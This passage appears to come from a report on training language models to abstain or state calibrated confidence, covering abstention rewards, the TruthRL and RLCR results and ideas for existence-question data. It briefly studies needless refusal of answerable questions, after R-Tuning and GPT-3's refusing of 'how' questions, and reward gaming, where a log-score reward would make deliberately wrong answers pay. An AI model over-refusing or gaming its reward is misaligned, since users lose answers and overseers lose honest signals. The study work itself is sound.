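This cut the loss from 15 points to about 2. On a set of ordinary instructions, self-distillation cut the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7, and attention-only training cut it to 0.9. Neither experiment trained the model to refuse, so it is unclear whether these methods would preserve old facts while teaching a model to admit ignorance.

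### Rewards for abstaining

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes answers with high scores more likely. This avoids much of the labelling problem, because the scores depend on what the model in training can do. Kang and colleagues compared two rewards. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and took away 3 for a wrong one, but the first also took away 3 for abstaining, while the second gave 0. The model guessed at unfamiliar questions under the first reward and abstained under the second. Under the second, an answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 3(1 − p) on average, so answering scores better than abstaining only when p is above 0.6.

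Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, applied the idea on a larger scale, with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The model answers each question several times, and training compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose that, out of eight answers, four are right, three are wrong and one is an abstention. The average reward is 1/8, so the abstention, at 0, is below average and becomes less likely. If only two are right and five are wrong, the average is −3/8 and the abstention becomes more likely. So, without anyone sorting the questions in advance, training favors abstention whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, which amounts to the 50% confidence threshold described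 earlier.

For comparison, Wei and colleagues also used a reward that gave −1 to both wrong answers and abstentions. The other comparison was their own version of R-Tuning, which trained the model to refuse any question it had failed in all 256 attempts. The table gives averages over four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without documents. Each abstention rate is the share of questions left after subtracting the right and wrong answers.

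| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None beyond the original | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| | R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| | Reward of 1 or −1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| | Reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None beyond the original | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| | R-Tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| | Reward of 1 or −1 | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
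| | Reward of 1, 0 or −1 | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

The three-part reward cut Llama's wrong answers by 33 points and its right answers by only about one point. It cut Qwen's wrong answers by 49 points and its right answers by 4. R-Tuning reduced both models' right answers much more, perhaps partly because a question that Llama got right once in 256 attempts was still labeled with a factual answer. The reward that treated abstention as an error raised accuracy but almost eliminated abstention and made both models wrong more often than before.

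The fall in right answers is a minimum estimate of needless refusal, because the model may also have learned to answer some questions it previously got wrong. The method works only if the model sometimes abstains, since training can only favour responses that the model produces. The Bielik models almost never refused, so a developer would probably have to fine-tune them on some refusals first.

Long answers are harder to score, and developers often use a second model, called a reward model, to judge them. Kang and colleagues showed that a reward model also guesses blindly when an answer concerns something unfamiliar. If it gives such answers high scores, the main model learns to make things up. They found that scoring unfamiliar claims too high did more harm than scoring them too low, and that reward models designed to avoid such overestimates led to more accurate biographies and plot summaries.

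### Rewards for stating confidence

A model can also answer every question and say how confident it is. Damani and colleagues at MIT trained models this way in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), using a method called RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, the reward for an answer with stated confidence q is:

R = c − (q − c)²

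Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score. A right answer with a confidence of 1 earns 1 point, a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, and a wrong answer with a confidence of 1 loses 1.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated probability q equals p, and that reward is p². For p = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 1 gives 0.40. Since p² increases with p, the model also maximizes its average reward by giving the answer to which it assigns the highest probability of being right.

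That second property would not hold with some other measures of calibration. The logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, but its penalty has no upper limit. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would score 0.30 − 0.61, or −0.31, on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would score 0, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose. With the Brier score, the honest answer averages 0.09, which is higher than the 0 for the deliberately wrong one.

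*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it, including on kinds of questions outside the training data, with little effect on accuracy. RLCR also did better than separate classifiers trained to assign confidence afterwards.

Even well-calibrated confidence that a thing exists does not show whether the model remembers it. As the earlier worked case showed, a model can be rightly confident that a name is real without recognising it.

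### Using existence questions in training

None of these experiments tested how best to use existence questions as training data, so the recommendations here are inferences from the results.

If a model has no memory of either an obscure village or an invented observatory, it would be better to train it to give the same answer about both, based on what it remembers. If it were trained to say "I don't recognise it" about the village and "It does not exist" about the observatory, it could only choose between those answers by how the names look. The training would therefore teach it to recognise how researchers make up names.

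| What the model remembers | "Is it real?" | "Where is it?" |
|---|---|---|
| Facts, including the location | "Yes" | The location |
| The name, but not the location | "I have heard of it" | "I have heard of it but don't recall where it is" |
| That it comes from a story | "No, it is fictional" | The location in the story, described as fiction |
| Nothing | "I don't recognise the name, but it may exist" | "I don't recognise the name" |
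| Nothing, about a kind of thing it knows almost completely, such as countries | "Almost certainly not" | "I don't think it exists" |

Developers could identify the first row by sampling the model's answers, as Gekhman and colleagues did. The second row is harder, because failing to recall a location doesn't show whether the model recognises the name. Developers, unlike outside researchers, have the training text and can count how often a name appears in it. The count measures exposure rather than recognition, but the model probably recognises a name that appears thousands of times.

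For each name, the training data should include a question about whether the thing exists and a question about where it is. GPT-OSS 20B rarely said that invented things were real when asked directly, but it still gave locations for most of them, so learning to answer "no" to the existence question might not change how a model answers the location question. Both kinds of question also need examples that the model can answer, or it could learn to refuse any question that begins with "where", much as GPT-3 did with "how".

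No training example should state facts about an invented thing as though it were real. In Kaplan's experiments, names like "Bergadena" damaged real knowledge the most, and realistic test names are usually made similarly. Documents that treated invented things as real also made Qwen more likely to accept other invented names as real. But if most of the unfamiliar names in the training data were followed by a denial, the model might learn to deny that unfamiliar real things exist, so the data should also include many obscure real entities.

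Any test of the trained model should use kinds of names that were not in its training data. If developers trained it on recombined real names, they could test it on names generated from letter statistics, names written by people, and real names that sound invented. A model that has learned to detect missing memories should refuse unfamiliar real and invented names at similar rates. If it refuses invented names much more often than equally unfamiliar real ones, it has probably learned to recognize invented names. The results should also include how often it refuses questions about things it knew before the training, since the R-Tuning results on invented concepts did not include this rate.

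A more direct experiment would test whether the training labels need to match what the model remembers. Researchers could take two models of similar ability and label the same questions according to what each remembers. They would then train one copy of each model on its own labels and another copy on the other model's labels. The copies trained on the other model's labels should refuse more questions they could have answered and guess at more they could not, particularly where the two models' memories differ. If they did as well as the others, the models would have learned to judge which subjects are generally obscure, and one data set might be enough for both.
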